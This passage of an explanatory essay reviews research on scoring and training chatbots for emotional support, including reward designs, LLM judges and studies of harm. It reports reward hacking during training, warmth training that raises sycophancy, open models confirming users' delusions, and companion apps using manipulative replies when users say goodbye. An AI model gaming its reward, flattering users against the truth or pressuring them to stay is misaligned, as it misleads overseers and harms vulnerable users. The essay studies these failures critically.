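| GPT-4o | 4.3 | 2.1 | 1.5 | 1.4 |
| SoulChat2.0 (built for counselling) | 4.4 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.6 |

With ordinary users, the best systems all scored so close to the maximum that their results barely differed. Their scores differed more with difficult users, and even GPT-5.4 did poorly at guided exploration. It sometimes recovered well, though. When one simulated user rejected its question and asked for practical help, GPT-5.4 acknowledged the mismatch and gave advice that fitted the situation.

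The size of the drop depends partly on how the researchers built the difficult user. At each turn, the program had a 30% chance of making the user's emotional state worse, however good the last reply had been. In a separate test with SoulChat2.0, this emotional volatility alone cut the empathy score from 4.44 to 2.16, nearly the whole drop. Reluctance to disclose cut it only to 4.14. Real people can also get more upset when a supporter has done nothing wrong, but it seems unfair to count this against the supporter's empathy.

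The judge gave nearly every system about 1 out of 5 for improving the difficult users' mood, so its scores on that criterion were little use for telling good systems from bad ones.

### What a single reply can't reveal

The replies that ESConv's supporters had originally sent ranked lowest in *HEART*, below every model, with a score of 1343.1. Many may have been poor. But the original supporters were in the middle of a conversation and could leave some things for later, while everyone who wrote for *HEART* had only one message to impress a rater. A short question that worked well as the tenth message of thirty could easily rank below three polished sentences.

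A score for a single reply also comes before the user has said whether the reply was right. The user could answer Reply B with "Yes, that's exactly it" or with "I guess. Mostly I keep thinking that I picked the day." A bystander, expert or LLM judge would have given Reply B the same score in both cases. The recipient could have scored it more accurately, but even they couldn't have rated how the supporter would handle a correction they hadn't made yet.

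EPITOME scores each reply separately from the rest of the conversation. Reply C gets its points for asking about the dog and the father, even if the supporter then ignores the answer. If a model sent Reply A five times in one conversation, it would score 3 out of 6 each time, even though the user would probably notice the repetition by the third.

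## How models are trained to give supportive replies

The simplest way to train a supportive chatbot is to have it imitate supportive conversations. Real counselling transcripts are private, so language models now write many of these conversations. In *EmoTrace*, Weng, Liu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1-mini play both the distressed client and the counsellor in 1,114 conversations, then trained an open model on them. They thought the clients in earlier synthetic datasets were too calm and compliant, so they steered theirs through three emotional stages, the second of them turbulent.

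Two other language models rated the quality of empathy in these conversations at 4.49 out of 5, compared with 4.11 for the best of four earlier datasets. But a model trained to imitate these conversations mostly learns to reply the way GPT-4.1-mini does when it plays a counsellor. If those replies follow a template, the new model's replies probably will too.

### Choosing a strategy before replying

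A model can use the strategy labels in ESConv and similar datasets to learn to pick a strategy and then write a reply that fits it. For the message about the dog, it might pick "reflection of feelings" and write something like Reply B. But the human supporter may have picked a poor strategy, so a model that copies the labels may learn to make the same mistake.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Affective Flow Language Model for Emotional Support Conversation*, try out alternatives instead. One language model plays the distressed person, another plays the supporter, and a third scores the supporter's replies. From the same point in a conversation, the program tries different strategies and follows each one for up to three more turns. Each reply gets marks from 0 to 5 for empathy (E), information quality (I), naturalness (H) and the effectiveness of its strategy (S), which the program combines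 into a reward:

r = (0.1E + 0.1I + 0.1H + 0.2S) / 2.5

The maximum reward is 1, with empathy counting for a fifth of the total and strategy for two fifths. The program values a strategy by averaging the rewards of the turns that follow it. This suits follow-up questions, because a question that receives a low reward itself can still be rated highly if its answer makes better replies possible.

Training then treats value as a flow through the conversation that divides among the possible strategies. The flow at a later point should equal the flow at an earlier point multiplied by the probabilities of the strategies chosen in between. If the flow at the dog message is 1 and the branch that begins with a question should receive 0.6, the model should learn to ask a question 60% of the time.

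The trained model chose the same strategy as the crowdworkers who acted as supporters in ESConv 65.1% of the time, compared with 58.4% for GPT-4o and 61.2% for Claude 3.5. This is an odd way to test a method that searches for strategies that work, because a model would score lower whenever it chose a better strategy than the crowdworker did.

### RLVER: rewarding how a simulated user feels at the end

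Other methods reward the reply itself. In *ESCRAG-R1* (2026), a reward model learns from pairs of replies to score the preferred one higher, and this score becomes part of the reward. It scores each reply before the user reacts. In *RLVER*, Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) wait for a simulated user's reaction before giving the reward.

Researchers turned SAGE, the method behind SentientBench, into a training environment. DeepSeek-V3 plays the user and updates the user's emotion score, from 0 to 100, after each reply. The conversation ends early if the score falls to 0. The final score divided by 100 is the reward for the whole conversation.

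Suppose a simulated user starts with a score of 40 and sends the message about the dog. A good reflection raises the score to 55, a list of tips lowers it to 45, and a question about the father raises it to 80. The final score gives a reward of 0.80. If that beats the model's usual result, training makes all three replies more likely, even the tips that lowered the score. This mistake should average out over many conversations, because those with tips will tend to end with lower scores, but learning which replies help this way is slow and noisy.

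The researchers call this reward "verifiable", a term from training on mathematics, where a program can check whether an answer is right. No program can check an emotion score that way. The simulated user gives reasons for each change in the score, so a reader can follow how it was reached, but it is still a language model's estimate of how an imaginary person would feel.

The 500 training scenarios cover eight hidden user goals. Some users want advice or a critical analysis of what went wrong, while others want deep empathy or just someone to listen. In 66 scenarios the user wants the model to agree that they are not at fault, and in 57 they want praise for what they did. So in about a quarter of the scenarios, the model is rewarded for agreeing with the user or praising them.

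Wang and colleagues trained several versions of a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. Some had to write out their reasoning before each reply ("thinking"), while others replied directly. The table shows the versions trained with PPO, one of the two standard algorithms the team tried.

| Model | SentientBench score | Conversations that failed | Everyday chat score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 13.3 | 76% | 37.8 |
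| Trained without thinking | 61.7 | 23% | 53.4 |
| Trained with thinking | 79.2 | 9% | 62.1 |
| GPT-4o | 79.9 | 4% | 80.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82.4 | 4% | 83.3 |

After training, the small model was almost as good as GPT-4o at emotional support, and its mathematics score fell only slightly, from 77.8 to 76.6. But DeepSeek-V3 played the users in both training and testing, and the test scenarios had the same eight goals as the training scenarios. When the simulated users only wanted to chat about everyday things, the trained model improved less and stayed well behind GPT-4o.

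The researchers had DeepSeek-V3 label the strategies in the models' replies to see what the models had learned. Praise and "deep empathy" became much more common, and deep empathy rose about eightfold in the version with thinking. Advice stayed rare, but its average effect on the simulated user changed from about −4 points to slightly positive, which suggests that the model got better at choosing when to give it.

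"Deep empathy" is a broad label here that covers grasping a hidden intention, restating the problem and telling a personal story. The scheme has no category for follow-up questions (the closest is saying one is willing to listen), so it is unclear whether the models learned to ask them more often.

Wang and colleagues report that models trained without a thinking step tended to settle on safe, generic replies such as "I'm here for you". Yet the version in the table scored 61.7, almost the same as OpenAI's o3 (62.7). Either its replies were less generic than Wang and colleagues describe, or the simulated users were fairly content with generic comfort.

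The researchers also tried training with a more difficult simulated user, who never revealed the hidden goal and mostly responded well only to replies that addressed it. This user reacted positively to 33% of the supporter's strategies, compared with 52% for the ordinary one. Models trained this way scored lower. The version with thinking reached 66.4 instead of 79.2, and the version without thinking reached only 19.8. Even when tested on difficult users, the thinking model trained with ordinary users did better than the one trained with difficult users (59.6 against 44.7).

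Their explanation is that a model that almost never gets a good reaction can't learn which of its replies came closest to getting one. This is a problem for developers who want models to cope with difficult users like the ones in Yang and colleagues' study. Starting with easy users and adding harder ones later might avoid it.

### MICA: rewarding the progress made by each reply

A single reward at the end of a conversation doesn't show which replies helped. *EIBench* (2026) adds a reward for every turn that leaves the simulated user less upset or more willing to engage. *MICA* (Zhang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) also rewards each turn, but uses a more detailed picture of what the user needs.

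One training method represents the user's three needs in the EMPA benchmark as a point in three dimensions: understanding (x), someone to share and soothe the feeling (y), and help in moving forward (z). At the origin, (0, 0, 0), the user has no unmet needs. The distance from the origin is √(x² + y² + z²), and the reward for a reply is how much it reduces this distance.

Suppose the user with the dog starts at (3, 4, 0), a distance of 5 from the origin. A reply that fully meets the second need moves them to (3, 0, 0), a distance of 3, so the reward is 2. If the next reply is a list of coping tips that changes nothing, the reward is 0. If the tips upset the user and move them back to (3, 4, 0), the reward is −2.

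Under this formula, reducing the largest need earns the most. From (3, 4, 0), reducing the second need by one point earns 0.76, while reducing the first by one point earns only 0.53. The third need, for help moving forward, is already zero, so an encouraging push would take it past zero and lose about 0.1.

The reward is based on how much closer a reply brings the user to the origin, because the user's final distance also depends on earlier replies. The useless tips get 0, since the previous reply had already brought the user to a distance of 3. A reply that brings a much more distressed user from a distance of 15 to 10 gets 5. Rewarding only the final distance would score the tips above this reply, which helped far more.

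Zhang and colleagues compared the two rewards on Qwen3-8B, which scored 13.3 on EMPA before training. When training compared replies from different points in several conversations, rewarding position raised the score to 18.2, while rewarding change raised it to 38.5. The gap was much smaller when training compared only replies at the same turn, along with everything that followed from them (31.5 for position, 34.0 for change). This makes sense because simulated users at the same turn have usually made more similar progress than those at different turns.

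Some good replies, such as questions, help only later in the conversation, so MICA combines a reply's immediate reward with the sum of all rewards from that turn onwards, with each later turn counting 5% less than the one before. During training, the model holds four conversations from the same starting situation. MICA compares a reply's immediate reward with those of all the other replies in the four conversations, but it compares the reply's long-run sum only with the sums at the same turn. It gives the two comparisons equal weight.

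When the researchers gave the long-run signal more weight, the average test conversation grew from about 27 turns to 32. They welcome this because support often takes time, but it could also mean that the model took longer to help.

Qwen2.5-7B's EMPA score rose from 15.7 to 58.2, but it still passed only about nine of the 30 test cases, up from none. The much larger Qwen3-32B rose from 68.9 to 84.2, close to Claude 3.5 Sonnet's 85.1. On two tests that don't use EMPA's simulated users, Qwen2.5-7B improved by only 1.3 points (EQ-Bench) and 2.7 points (EmoBench). Smaller gains are unsurprising because those tests measure somewhat different skills, but they leave it unclear how much the model learned about supporting people, as opposed to satisfying EMPA's simulated users.

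The paper includes a conversation with one of the trained models. The simulated user is happy because she has finally learned to parallel park after years of feeling clumsy. The model's 12 replies pick up details of her story but ask almost nothing beyond an "isn't it?". In three of them, the model tells her in slightly different words that she didn't suddenly become better or stronger. Twice it calls something more moving or more precious than "any external success". The judge gave 11 of the 12 replies the same marks, one point on each need, and the simulated user seemed delighted every time. A real person might well have noticed the repetition. One example can't show how typical this is, but the researchers chose it to illustrate what the model does well.

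### CARE: a new rubric for every turn

RLVER and MICA both respond to the state of the conversation, but neither writes out what a good reply should do at a particular moment. Huang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the scoring criteria themselves should change as the conversation develops. In their method, CARE, a second model reads the conversation before each reply and writes a new rubric with three parts:

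- Cognitive empathy means understanding the user's situation and state of mind, beyond restating them.
- Affective empathy means recognising and validating the feeling without exaggerated or formulaic displays.
- Proactive empathy means strengthening the user's ability to move forward, beyond advice or general encouragement.

Each part *d* has a weight *w*, and the three weights add up to 1. It also has a list of criteria. A third model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, scores the reply from 0 to 1 on every criterion, and the reward is

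r = Σ w_d × (average score on the criteria in part d)

Here is how Replies B and D might score as answers to the dog message, using invented numbers. For example, Reply B's 0.9 for cognitive empathy could be the average of 1.0 for connecting the dog with the father and 0.8 for offering its guess tentatively.

| Part of the rubric | Weight | Reply B (specific reflection) | Reply D (condolence and tips) |
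|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive | 0.30 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Affective | 0.45 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Proactive | 0.25 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Reward | | 0.68 | 0.48 |

Three weeks later, the user asks what other people do in the evenings. The rubric might now give proactive empathy a weight of 0.45 and affective empathy a weight of 0.25. If the scores stayed the same, Reply B would still win, by 0.56 to 0.48. But the criteria change too. If the proactive criterion now required a suggestion for something to do in the evenings, Reply D might score 1.0 on it and Reply B 0, and Reply D would win by 0.66 to 0.47.

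The invented weights are about as uneven as the ones Huang and colleagues publish. Affective empathy got 0.45 for a parent who blamed themselves for a son's withdrawal, and proactive empathy got 0.45 for someone with a leaking pipe and an unhelpful brother. Because the weights are only mildly uneven, the criteria probably account for much of the method's performance. An experiment on SentientBench also suggests this. The full method scored 91.4. With equal weights, it scored 64.2, and with a fixed set of six criteria instead of changing ones, it scored 41.6.

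#### How the rubric writer learns

The rubric writer, a version of Qwen3-8B, was first trained on 1,500 example rubrics. DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote these from conversations in ESConv and a second dataset, using the supporter's next reply and the strategies they had used. The rubrics average nearly eight criteria and 970 words each.

The researchers then used 2,800 pairs of replies from several strong language models, which had continued conversations with human users. Three annotators judged each pair, and a majority vote decided which reply was preferred. The rubric writer received a reward when its rubric gave the preferred reply a higher score. It received a smaller reward for putting the most weight on the kind of empathy that the preferred reply used most.

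This second stage greatly improved CARE's performance; without it, CARE scored only 28.2 on SentientBench. It also changed the weights in the rubrics. Before this stage, cognitive empathy had the highest weight throughout a conversation. Afterwards, affective empathy had the highest weight in the early turns, and cognitive empathy overtook it at around turn 8. That roughly matches the idea that a supporter should acknowledge a feeling before helping someone make sense of it, though the conversations used to train the chatbot were only eight turns long.

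In a test on 166 new pairs, the reply that people preferred scored higher on the rubrics 59.4% of the time and lower 29.1% of the time, with the rest tied. Excluding ties, the scores matched people's preferences about two times in three. The replies all came from strong models, so the two replies in many pairs were probably hard to rank. Still, training a model closely on a reward that often conflicts with people's preferences can move its replies away from what people prefer.

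#### The results depend on the judge

Huang and colleagues added CARE to both RLVER and MICA, using Qwen2.5-7B, and had three language models judge the results. These are the EMPA scores, where CARE refers to the version based on RLVER:

| Judge | Before training | RLVER | MICA | CARE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 15.38 | 26.05 | 52.10 | 95.77 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 15.95 | 14.65 | 28.11 | 83.54 |
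| GPT-5.5 | 22.97 | 19.19 | 25.42 | 38.44 |

All three judges ranked CARE first, which is good evidence that it beats the other two methods on this test. It is much less clear how good the trained model is. On SentientBench, 88% of conversations counted as successful with Gemini as the judge, but only 30% did with GPT-5.5, so the model may meet most users' needs or usually fail to.

With every judge, CARE also improved the overall score on EQ-Bench 3 but scored lower than MICA on warmth (for example, 7.2 against 9.3 with Gemini as judge). The gains were mostly in insight and emotional reasoning. A model trained this way may sound less warm but show a better understanding of the user's situation, which would be a reasonable exchange if that understanding is accurate.

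### Ways to earn the reward without helping

A model in training can find ways to raise its reward that its developers didn't intend. *Learning to Simulate Human Dialogue* (2026) describes several that appeared when a small language model judged the replies. The aim of that training was realistic conversation, not comfort, but the tricks are relevant:

- writing very long replies
- needlessly reaffirming details from the conversation
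- asking superfluous clarifying questions
- offering several possible replies in brackets
- repeating recent messages word for word

Good supporters also show understanding by mentioning details and asking questions, so a reward for either is easy to exploit. The researchers filtered out some of the tricks and added a reward based on length, which led to new tricks. The tricks worked less well on Claude Opus 4.5, but the researchers couldn't use it for training because of its cost and usage limits.

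*Echo-N1* (2025) studied the same problem in training for empathetic dialogue. Giving the judge a reference answer and having it score replies pass or fail, rather than on a graded scale, made the reward harder to exploit. Pass-or-fail scoring may help because adding another sentence of sympathy to a reply that already passes doesn't raise its score. But it also gives a barely acceptable reply the same score as an excellent one. Using a reference answer has a drawback in emotional support, since Reply B and a well-chosen question could both be good answers to the same message.

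Wang and colleagues say that RLVER's models did not succeed by writing more, because the best version's replies got longer only after its empathy scores had risen. This is fair evidence that length didn't drive the scores, but it doesn't rule out flattery, which some simulated users explicitly wanted.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025) warn in *PEER* that this kind of training can also amplify repetitive patterns. That fits what Zhan and colleagues found when they rewarded small models only for high-quality counselling replies. In PEER, the model analyses the conversation, infers the user's emotional state and picks a strategy before it replies, and it is rewarded for these steps as well as for the reply. The researchers report more empathy with no loss of variety. The reply still needs checking, though, because correct reasoning can end in a stock phrase.

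### Language models training and testing each other

In RLVER, MICA and CARE, language models play the users, produce the reward and judge the final result. In RLVER, DeepSeek-V3 did all three. The risk is that these models share a bias, such as the one towards warm but generic replies that *HEART* found in LLM judges. If a simulated user has that bias, training will make such replies more common, and an LLM judge will score the change as an improvement.

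Researchers usually respond by changing the judge. Zhang and colleagues trained MICA with three different language models as judges, and the final EMPA scores differed by at most 2.7 points. The three judges and Gemini 2.5 Pro also largely agreed on which needs each reply met. So MICA's results don't depend on one judge's quirks, but they could still depend on something all these models share.

In CARE's results, RLVER greatly improved Qwen2.5-7B on SentientBench, which uses the same kind of simulated user as RLVER's training. On EMPA, which uses a different kind, the trained model did no better than the untrained one according to both Gemini and GPT-5.5. It did improve according to DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which is related to the model used in its training. This suggests that a model can become very good at satisfying one kind of simulated user without becoming better at supporting another, let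 alone a real person.

Simulated users are still a reasonable choice for training. RLVER's training ran for at least 350 steps of 32 conversations each, or more than 11,000 conversations. Asking that many distressed people to talk to a half-trained model would be slow, expensive and probably unethical. The case for simulated users is much weaker in the final test, when a few hundred willing people could talk to the finished model and that could be enough.

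None of the three papers reports such a test. The closest is CARE's human evaluation, in which 15 annotators with backgrounds in psychology compared the systems' next replies in 50 conversations, without knowing which system wrote which. Excluding ties, they chose CARE's reply 51.5% of the time, RLVER's 24.6% and MICA's 23.9%. CARE won clearly, so its advantage doesn't depend entirely on using language models as judges. But the annotators were judging single replies to other people, and all three systems were versions of the same small model. The comparison didn't include the untrained model or a human supporter.

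Even an evaluation by people can be partly circular. In Zhu and colleagues' evaluation, GPT-5 played the distressed person, so the annotators who ranked the models could only judge how well each one had responded to GPT-5.

Evidence on how people respond to a model trained with emotion rewards comes from a different field, task-oriented dialogue. Feng, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *All Learning Has an Emotional Basis, So Does Task-Oriented Dialogue*, trained a system that helps people with practical tasks by searching a database. During training, the system wrote several possible replies to the same message, and a simulated user reacted to each with a positive, neutral or negative emotion (+1, 0 or −1). The reward for each reply depended on how much better the reaction was than the average for all the replies to that message. The system was also rewarded for completing the task.

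In the human evaluation, the main differences were in how the system repaired misunderstandings, asked for clarification and ended the conversation. It is encouraging that an emotion reward had any effect on clarification. But someone who wants information from a database has a goal that both sides can check. The result may not carry over to someone whose dog died this morning, who may have no such goal.

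A fairly simple and useful trial of RLVER, MICA or CARE would have people with a problem of their own talk to either the trained model or the same model before training, without knowing which, and then say how well understood they felt. The researchers would also need to check whether training had made the model less accurate or more willing to agree with false beliefs. The RLVER and CARE papers test mathematics, coding and instruction following, and performance mostly held up, but those tests don't measure whether a model tells users they did nothing wrong when they did.

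### Whether any of this rewards specificity or questions

None of these methods has a permanent score for specificity or for follow-up questions. RLVER rewards a specific reflection only if the simulated user feels better at the end of the conversation, and MICA only if the judge rates it as meeting a need. Wang and colleagues wrote a scale that comes close to measuring specificity, but they used it only to examine the models after training. On this scale, a reply gets 1 out of 5 for a stock phrase such as "I'm sorry", 3 for connecting a feeling with the event behind it, and 4 for putting an unstated feeling into words.

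CARE comes closest, because its rubrics can include criteria that fit only one conversation. A criterion such as "recognises that the dog was the user's last link to their father" would reward Reply B but not Reply A. However, CARE doesn't require criteria this specific. A rubric could also include "validation of the user's grief", which Reply A might satisfy.

CARE's effect on questions was mixed. Adding it to MICA made the model ask more questions and paraphrase less. Adding it to RLVER shifted the model away from paraphrasing and advice, mainly towards reappraisal, such as telling the user that they had spared the dog a lot of pain. The same reward can therefore lead to different habits, depending on the rest of the training. Neither change shows that users would feel better understood.

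Developers could reward specificity directly by scoring replies with the test of whether they would fit another user. A judge would read a reply and five messages from different bereaved people, then guess which message it answers. The judge would find Reply B easy to match and Reply A hard. But the score would have the same weaknesses as the test, so a model could score well by reciting a few details in every reply or by making specific guesses that are wrong.

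Rewarding a model for the number of questions it asks would have similar problems. It would make more sense to score each question by what happens after the user answers. The long-run signals in Affective Flow and MICA already do something like this, but a simulated user supplies the answers. In a test of how well a model learns from answers, the person answering should be able to say "No, it's not that", and the reward for the next reply should depend on how it handles the correction.

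## Agreement, dependence and prolonged use

Developers could defend training models to score higher for empathy with an argument that has three premises:

1. People in distress benefit from feeling heard.
2. The scores track how heard people feel.
3. Pursuing higher scores does no other harm.

The first premise is plausible, at least for how people feel right after a conversation. The second is doubtful because most of the scores come from bystanders or language models. Even with a perfect measure of feeling heard, the argument would fail if the third premise were false. A chatbot might make people feel heard by agreeing with things that aren't true, or keep them talking when they would be better off asleep or with a friend.

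### Validating a feeling without endorsing a belief

Suppose a user writes, "The room went quiet again when I walked in. They're working together to get me fired, I know it." A chatbot could reply in several ways:

| Reply | The feeling | The belief |
|---|---|---|
| "It's awful that they're doing this to you." | Validates it | Endorses it |
| "A room going quiet like that would put anyone on edge." | Validates it | Leaves it open |
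| "I'm sure they were just talking about lunch." | Skips it | Rejects it |
| "How long have they been planning this?" | Skips it | Takes it for granted |

"It's awful that they're doing this to you" would probably score well for empathy. EPITOME, for example, rewards warmth and concern and has no penalty for accepting an unchecked accusation. Asking how long they have been planning it is a specific follow-up question, so a reply can be specific and still be sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of the truth or their own interests.

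Colleagues do sometimes plot against someone, and the chatbot can't check whether that is happening here. The remark about the quiet room is reasonable either way. The chatbot could then ask what happened just before the room went quiet, which would help the user separate what they saw from what they concluded.

The words "I know it" may also affect the reply. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute found that a user's stated certainty affects how sycophantic a model is.

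### Training a model to be warm

Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026), in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, tested whether warmth makes models less reliable. They told GPT-4o to rewrite ChatGPT's replies from 1,617 conversations with people in a warmer style without changing the facts. They trained five models on the rewritten replies: GPT-4o, Mistral Small, Qwen2.5-32B and two sizes of Llama 3.1. Each warm model and its original version answered the same questions on general knowledge, common falsehoods, conspiracy theories and medicine.

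The original models got between 4% and 35% of the answers wrong, depending on the task. Warmth training raised the error rate by 7.4 percentage points on average, with the largest rise in medicine (8.6 points) and the smallest in general knowledge (4.9 points). The averages for all four tasks are below the range of 10 to 30 points given in the paper's abstract, so 7.4 is a better guide to the typical effect.

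The researchers also added personal remarks or mistaken beliefs to the questions. This changed the gap between the warm models and the originals:

| What the user wrote | Extra errors by the warm models (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The question alone | 7.4 |
| The question and an expression of sadness | 11.9 |
| The question and admiration for or deference to the model | 5.2 |
| The question and a wrong belief about the answer | 11.0 |
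| The question, a wrong belief and an emotion | 12.1 |

These figures come from several separate analyses, so small differences between the rows mean little. But the effect of sadness is large, which is worrying because supportive chatbots are meant to help people who are sad. In the paper's example, a user who feels down about everything says they think the Earth is flat. The original model's reply corrects them, while the warm model's reply expresses sympathy and agrees that the Earth is flat.

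Ibrahim and colleagues ran four checks on whether warmth was really the cause:

- The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard tests of knowledge and mathematics and refused harmful requests about as often. The one exception was the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on the knowledge test.
- The warm models wrote shorter replies, but after an adjustment for length they still made 7.0 points more errors.
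- Three of the models got the same training with replies rewritten in a cold, concise style. Their error rates ranged from 3 points higher than the originals' to 13 points lower.
- Telling models to be warm in their instructions, without any training, had a similar effect, though it was smaller and less consistent.

The comparison with cold training is the most convincing, because it shows that retraining a model on rewritten replies doesn't by itself make it less accurate. But cold replies may differ from warm ones in other ways, such as how directly they state a fact.

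So the third premise is false as a general claim, but it is less clear how much this matters for today's supportive chatbots. All five models date from 2024, and they learned warmth by imitating examples, whereas methods like RLVER and CARE use rewards. The questions had answers that the researchers could check, unlike most of what distressed people write about. The training also taught a general style of sympathy and validation, and nobody has tested whether training a model to make specific reflections would have the same drawback.

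The trade-off between warmth and honesty may also be avoidable. The researchers suggest that the two often conflict in the human conversations models learn from, and that raters may reward warmth over correctness. If so, developers could reward replies that are both warm and correct, or train models on examples of warm but honest disagreement, such as skilled therapists' replies.

### Users with delusions

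Agreement can do far more damage when the belief is a delusion. Clinicians who treat psychosis aim for what *Lost in Delusion* (Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues, 2026) calls non-collusive empathy. They acknowledge what the experience is like for the person without agreeing with the delusion, and steer towards coping, safety and professional help.

The researchers used 40 reported cases of chatbots reinforcing delusions to create 30 fictional users. Some believed the chatbot was conscious, some that they were in an exclusive relationship with it, and some that they had a divine mission. A language model played each user in two versions of the same conversation, one with the delusion and one with only the distress. Both versions lasted 16 turns, and in the last four the user talked about self-harm, suicide or harming others. Any difference between the versions should come mainly from the delusion.

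Another language model judged the replies. It scored how far each reply confirmed the delusion, from 0 to 2, and whether the reply urged the user to seek professional or social support. These are the averages for the last four turns:

| Model | Confirmed the delusion (0 to 2) | Urged support, distress only | Urged support, with delusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.07 | 100% | 100% |
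| GPT-5.5 | 0.02 | 97% | 98% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.36 | 63% | 71% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.69 | 59% | 49% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 1.08 | 42% | 12% |
| Qwen3 30B | 1.21 | 29% | 6% |

OLMo and Qwen3 were much less likely to suggest help when the user also had a delusion, even though they recognised the distress. When the researchers had the models assess the user before replying, every model recognised serious distress in most of the final messages, with or without a delusion. In one case, Qwen3 wrote in its private assessment that a woman had stopped taking her medication because she wanted to die, but then praised her courage in its reply.

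#### Whether empathy and safety conflict

In the open models' replies, empathy and safety often conflicted. When these models validated a deluded user's emotions, between 73% and 81% of the replies also went along with the delusion or with something harmful. In the conversations with distress only, the figure was 28% to 38%. "Went along with" includes replies that merely carried on without challenging the belief, but many replies did much worse. When one user described skipping lunch to keep texting, OLMo told them that a good chat is sometimes the best nourishment.

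For GPT-5.5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, fewer than 5% of validating replies were unsafe, but the two models differed in manner. One user decided that the chatbot was conscious because it had anticipated a clause in a contract. Claude explained that the clause was standard and told him to find human support, but it did little to acknowledge how he felt. GPT-5.5 was talking to a user who was self-harming and wanted to be understood by the chatbot, not "fixed". It replied, "I can understand that without agreeing that you should keep hurting yourself", and suggested words the user could say to a crisis line.

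So a reply can be both empathic and safe, and a safety score alone would not show the difference between these two. Claude's replies also scored as more dismissive overall (0.71 against 0.38, on a scale from 0 to 2). This comparison is shaky because human annotators agreed with one another much less about dismissiveness (0.27) than about safety (0.77 to 0.88).

Aquilina and colleagues conclude that the danger comes from repeatedly accepting the user's premises, not from validating emotions. In the delusional conversations, the longer a model had gone without challenging a premise, the less likely it was to suggest help (a correlation of −0.44). In the conversations with distress only, the correlation was mildly positive, which fits their conclusion. But longer runs of emotional validation also went with fewer suggestions of help in both kinds of conversation (about −0.33), so validation doesn't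 look harmless. These correlations pool all six models and may partly reflect weak models both accepting more premises and intervening less.

Telling a model to watch for distress made its replies less harmful in ordinary conversations, but the benefit disappeared with deluded users. Telling the open models to check for delusions before deciding how to respond made them confirm delusions less often. But some were bad at checking. OLMo missed 80% of the messages with delusions, and the smaller Llama model wrongly flagged 62% of those without.

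The researchers didn't test beliefs about persecution, so the results don't directly cover the user who suspects a plot at work. That case may be harder, because a model can't safely deny that someone's colleagues want them gone the way it can deny being conscious.

### Questions that help and questions that hold on

A chatbot can also do harm by making a conversation longer than the user wants. The same follow-up question can help users say more or just keep them on the product, often depending on when the chatbot asks it. For example, "What was she like with your dad?" is a kind question in the middle of a conversation about the user's dog, but it gives the user a reason to stay up if they have just written "I should try to sleep now".

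A reward based on conversation length, or on whether users reply, doesn't distinguish between these. Companies that earn money from advertising or subscriptions have a reason to want both.

In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) studied how companion apps respond when users say goodbye. Users did so in between 11% and 23% of conversations in three datasets, and in more than half of some of the longest conversations. The researchers had GPT-4o chat with each of six apps 200 times. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye such as "I think I'll log off now" and coded the app's reply.

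| App | Manipulative replies to a goodbye |
|---|---|
| PolyBuzz | 59% |
| Talkie | 57% |
| Replika | 31% |
| Character.ai | 26.5% |
| Chai | 13.5% |
| Flourish | 0% |

The most common tactic was to suggest that the user was leaving too soon. Others included hinting at something the user would miss, claiming to be hurt, pressing for an answer, and role-playing physical restraint. Some replies ignored the goodbye. The average of 37% excludes Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, which used none of these tactics. Flourish shows that an app can respond to a goodbye without them, but it doesn't prove that the other companies designed their replies to keep users from leaving. On three of the apps, the researchers talked to popular characters, some of which may just have been playing a clingy or dramatic role.

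In an experiment, 1,161 adults chatted with a GPT-4 companion for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could then leave or keep chatting.

| Reply to the goodbye | Extra time | Extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| A polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 |
| Claims to need the user | 42 seconds | 0.9 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 |
| Demands an answer | 55 seconds | 1.5 |
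| "Grabs" the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.6 |
| Wants to say "one more thing" | 98 seconds | 3.6 |

Every manipulative reply kept people longer than the polite farewell did. People stayed mainly because they were curious or angry, and enjoyment didn't explain the effect. Among those who sent another message, about three quarters repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely. One person reassured the chatbot that it had "been more than enough".

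The extra time averaged under a minute and a half, and the participants were paid and new to the chatbot. A lonely person who has talked to the same companion for a year might find it harder to leave, or might have learned to ignore the pleading. Either way, extra messages are poor evidence that a conversation is helping. A final experiment found that the same tactics could also hurt companies, because they made people feel more manipulated and more inclined to stop using the app.

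### Heavy use, loneliness and dependence

Researchers have more trouble establishing how months of heavy chatbot use affect people. The SmarterArticles blog post *Social Junk Food* (2026) describes a study of companion chatbot users published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in August 2026. Users who disclosed the most to their chatbots had the lowest well-being, especially if they had few people to talk to. The post's conclusion that confiding in a chatbot works "in the wrong direction" goes too far. Unhappy people with few friends have more to confide and fewer people to tell, so the link would exist even if the chatbot did them no harm, or some good.

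Trials don't easily settle the question either, because the heaviest users have generally chosen to be heavy users, even when researchers assign their chatbots at random. *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a 2026 review, describes a randomised trial that followed people for several weeks. Heavy or emotionally expressive use was linked to more loneliness and reliance for some people, while others seemed to get short-term relief.

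*A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* includes a study in which people who perceived more empathy in a chatbot were more attached to it, and more attached people had higher scores for chatbot addiction. If these links are causal, a model that scores higher for empathy could also make more people dependent.

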